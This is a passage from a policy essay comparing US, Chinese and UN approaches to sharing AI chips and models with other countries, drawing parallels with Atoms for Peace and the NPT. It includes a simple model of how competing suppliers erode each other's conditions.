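Chinese companies have delivered much more by publishing their models. A ministry or university abroad can download one without negotiating with Beijing and only has to accept a software licence. The Chinese government gains goodwill, and foreign engineers become familiar with Chinese tools. But the government gets little leverage over recipients, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded model.

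*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) interprets the offer as a strategy to slow the United States down. It argues that China would ignore international rules while American companies obeyed them, and would use the proposed organisation to obtain technology for itself and its allies. It cites Atoms for Peace as a warning, since some of that programme's equipment and trained people ended up in weapons programmes.

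Their argument is about China's motives, which readers cannot determine from the published plan. They disclose that an AI model largely wrote the part of their article on the Chinese plan and Atoms for Peace, working from one author's conversation with it. Their claim that sharing does not restrain a determined government fits India, but it fits less well with Japan and South Korea, which ratified the NPT after suppliers made nuclear help depend on it. Their preferred policy of denying China and its allies as much technology as possible would offer nothing to the many countries that belong to neither side.

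### What the United Nations can add

The United Nations can offer governments a place to meet and, if others contribute, money, but it has no chips or models to share. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which covers only non-military AI. It scheduled the dialogue's meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Every member state can attend without making any promise.

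Secretary-General António Guterres has also called for a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. In New Delhi in February 2026, he gave its target as $3 billion in voluntary contributions, which donors had not pledged.

If the fund reached its target and divided the money equally among 150 countries, each would receive $20 million. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, that would buy about 640 chips, with nothing left for electricity, buildings or staff. DataVolt's partnership with Super Micro alone is worth nearly seven times as much as the fund. The money would go much further if countries shared data centres, or spent it on training and local-language data.

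Like Eisenhower's pool, the fund depends on contributions from governments that may prefer to choose their own partners, as Congress did in 1954. The United States is unlikely to channel its AI exports through the United Nations. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that Washington rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

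### What suppliers ask for in return

The table compares the published terms. The Gulf agreements probably contain further conditions that the governments have kept secret.

| Offer | What recipients get | Main conditions | Known results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Chip quotas, doubled by agreement | Secure data centres, no diversion, American standards | None, because BIS never enforced it |
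| Gulf deals | Advanced chips and data centres | No diversion, investment in the United States | Permission for G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 top chips each |
| American AI Exports Program | Packages of chips, models and applications, usually for sale | Mostly American content, no Chinese suppliers | 33 consortia selected |
| Pax Silica | Joint projects and faster trade | Support for the coalition's principles | Fifteen signatories by June 2026 |
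| China's plan and proposed organisation | Training, infrastructure and a new forum | No published limits on use | Some training, with the organisation proposed in 2025 |
| Chinese open-weight models | Models to download | A software licence | Models available worldwide |
| United Nations | A forum and a proposed fund | None announced | A forum, and a $3 billion target for the fund |

The American terms most often address diversion, then commercial alignment, and much less often safe use. The Diffusion Rule's security standards would have reduced one danger by making weights harder to steal, and China's plan recommends safety testing. But neither document requires a recipient to test the models it trains or to stop if one proves dangerous.

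This order of priorities suits the United States, whose main concern is its competition with China. A condition against diversion keeps American chips away from a rival, and officials can check compliance through sales records. A promise of safe use would protect many countries, but is harder to define and check. Under Atoms for Peace, by contrast, the main formal promise was about how recipients themselves would use the technology, although the United States also wanted allies.

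Promotion and control also conflict within American policy. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it said the United States wanted the world to adopt American technology and also wanted to stop foreign data centres from helping China get round American restrictions. The United States therefore encourages a data centre owner in Malaysia to buy American chips while imposing new licence requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. This helps officials respond when smugglers move, but leaves buyers unsure what the terms will be next year.

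### How a second supplier weakens the conditions

A recipient with two suppliers can compare their conditions as well as their goods. Suppose an American offer is worth A to it and a Chinese offer is worth B. Meeting the American conditions costs it c, and meeting the Chinese ones costs it d. It will prefer the American offer when

A − c > B − d, or c < A − B + d

If A is 100 and there is no Chinese offer, the recipient will accept American conditions with a burden of up to 100. If a Chinese offer is worth 70 and its conditions have a burden of only 5, the recipient would gain 65 from it, so the limit on American conditions falls to 35. If the American conditions had a burden of 40, the recipient would choose China, although the American goods are better.

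For chips, B is still low. Egan argues that Gulf states could not simply turn to China, because Chinese companies were struggling to meet demand at home, and she cites an estimate that Chinese hardware was at least four years behind. She expects China to export aggressively once it can, so the United States may have only a few years to insist on strict conditions. For models, B is already high because Chinese companies give theirs away, which helps explain why most American conditions concern chips.

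The same thing happened during the Cold War. In *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller (2019) argue that superpower rivalry encouraged both sides to share civilian nuclear technology, because each wanted to win and keep the loyalty of other states. The Soviet Union asked for no inspections. Fear of less careful suppliers was one of John Hall's reasons for continuing Atoms for Peace in 1956.

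A supplier can respond by penalizing use of the alternative. The November 2026 rule warns that Washington may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or blacklist companies, according to The Vanguard USA. The threat of import restrictions might work on a country that exports heavily to the United States, but it would add to the fear of coercion that already makes governments want models they can run themselves.

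### Whether rivals could agree on limits

Competing suppliers can sometimes agree to make the same demands. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the NPT, although they were rivals on most other issues. Neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and the Soviet Union was especially worried about West Germany. After India's 1974 test, the two joined five other suppliers in talks on common export conditions, and these talks led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

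The formula above shows why common conditions help. Suppose the American and Chinese offers are still worth 100 and 70 to the recipient, and each supplier imposes a condition that reduces the value of its offer by 30. The American offer is then worth 70 and the Chinese offer 40, so the recipient gains nothing by switching. Suppliers can keep competing on price and quality without competing on safety.

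Two differences make such an agreement harder for AI. First, the superpowers already had nuclear weapons, so a treaty that limited other countries required them to give up little. The United States and China are still competing to develop the most capable AI, and the United States uses chip controls to restrain China itself. Second, neither superpower in the 1960s depended on the other for enriched uranium, whereas Chinese developers still want American chips. China would have little reason to help enforce rules that also kept those chips from its own companies.

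The United States and China might still agree on a narrower limit. A terrorist group with an AI model that could guide it through making a biological weapon would endanger both countries. Each could promise not to publish the weights of any model that an agreed test shows has this ability, or offer it to foreign customers without monitoring. Chinese developers publish more of their best models than American developers do, so this would restrict them more, and Beijing would probably ask for something in exchange.

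Small agreements have some precedent. In 2024 the United States and China each supported the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step limited what either country could build or sell.

The US–China AI dialogue announced in September 2026 has not filled that gap. The two governments agreed to further talks and a channel for discussing AI incidents, but did not announce common conditions for supplying chips or models to other countries. In November, as Trump prepared to visit China, his Commerce Department was preparing new rules against the diversion of chips there, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*. The incident channel could help in a crisis, and the two governments could take up sharing in later talks, as the NPT itself came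 13 years after the first American nuclear cooperation agreements.

### Countries that neither side courts

Competition between the United States and China helps the recipients that both want as partners. The UAE has money and energy, and India has a huge market. A small, poor country may have nothing comparable to offer. Its case under the American export programme is weaker still if it has few paying customers and there is no Chinese bid for Washington to defeat. Pax Silica mostly attracts countries that can contribute capital, minerals or industrial skills.

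In a February 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sam Winter-Levy and Anton Leicht drew attention to the countries left out of both offers. These countries can download Chinese models, but many lack the electricity and hardware to make much use of them. They have the most to gain from the UN fund but the least power to make richer governments pay for it.

Atoms for Peace reached some countries of this kind because grants for research reactors were an inexpensive way to win goodwill during the Cold War. Egan's computing credits for universities and public bodies are probably the closest AI equivalent. A supplier could give them to many countries, ask each recipient to record who used them, and cancel them after a serious breach.
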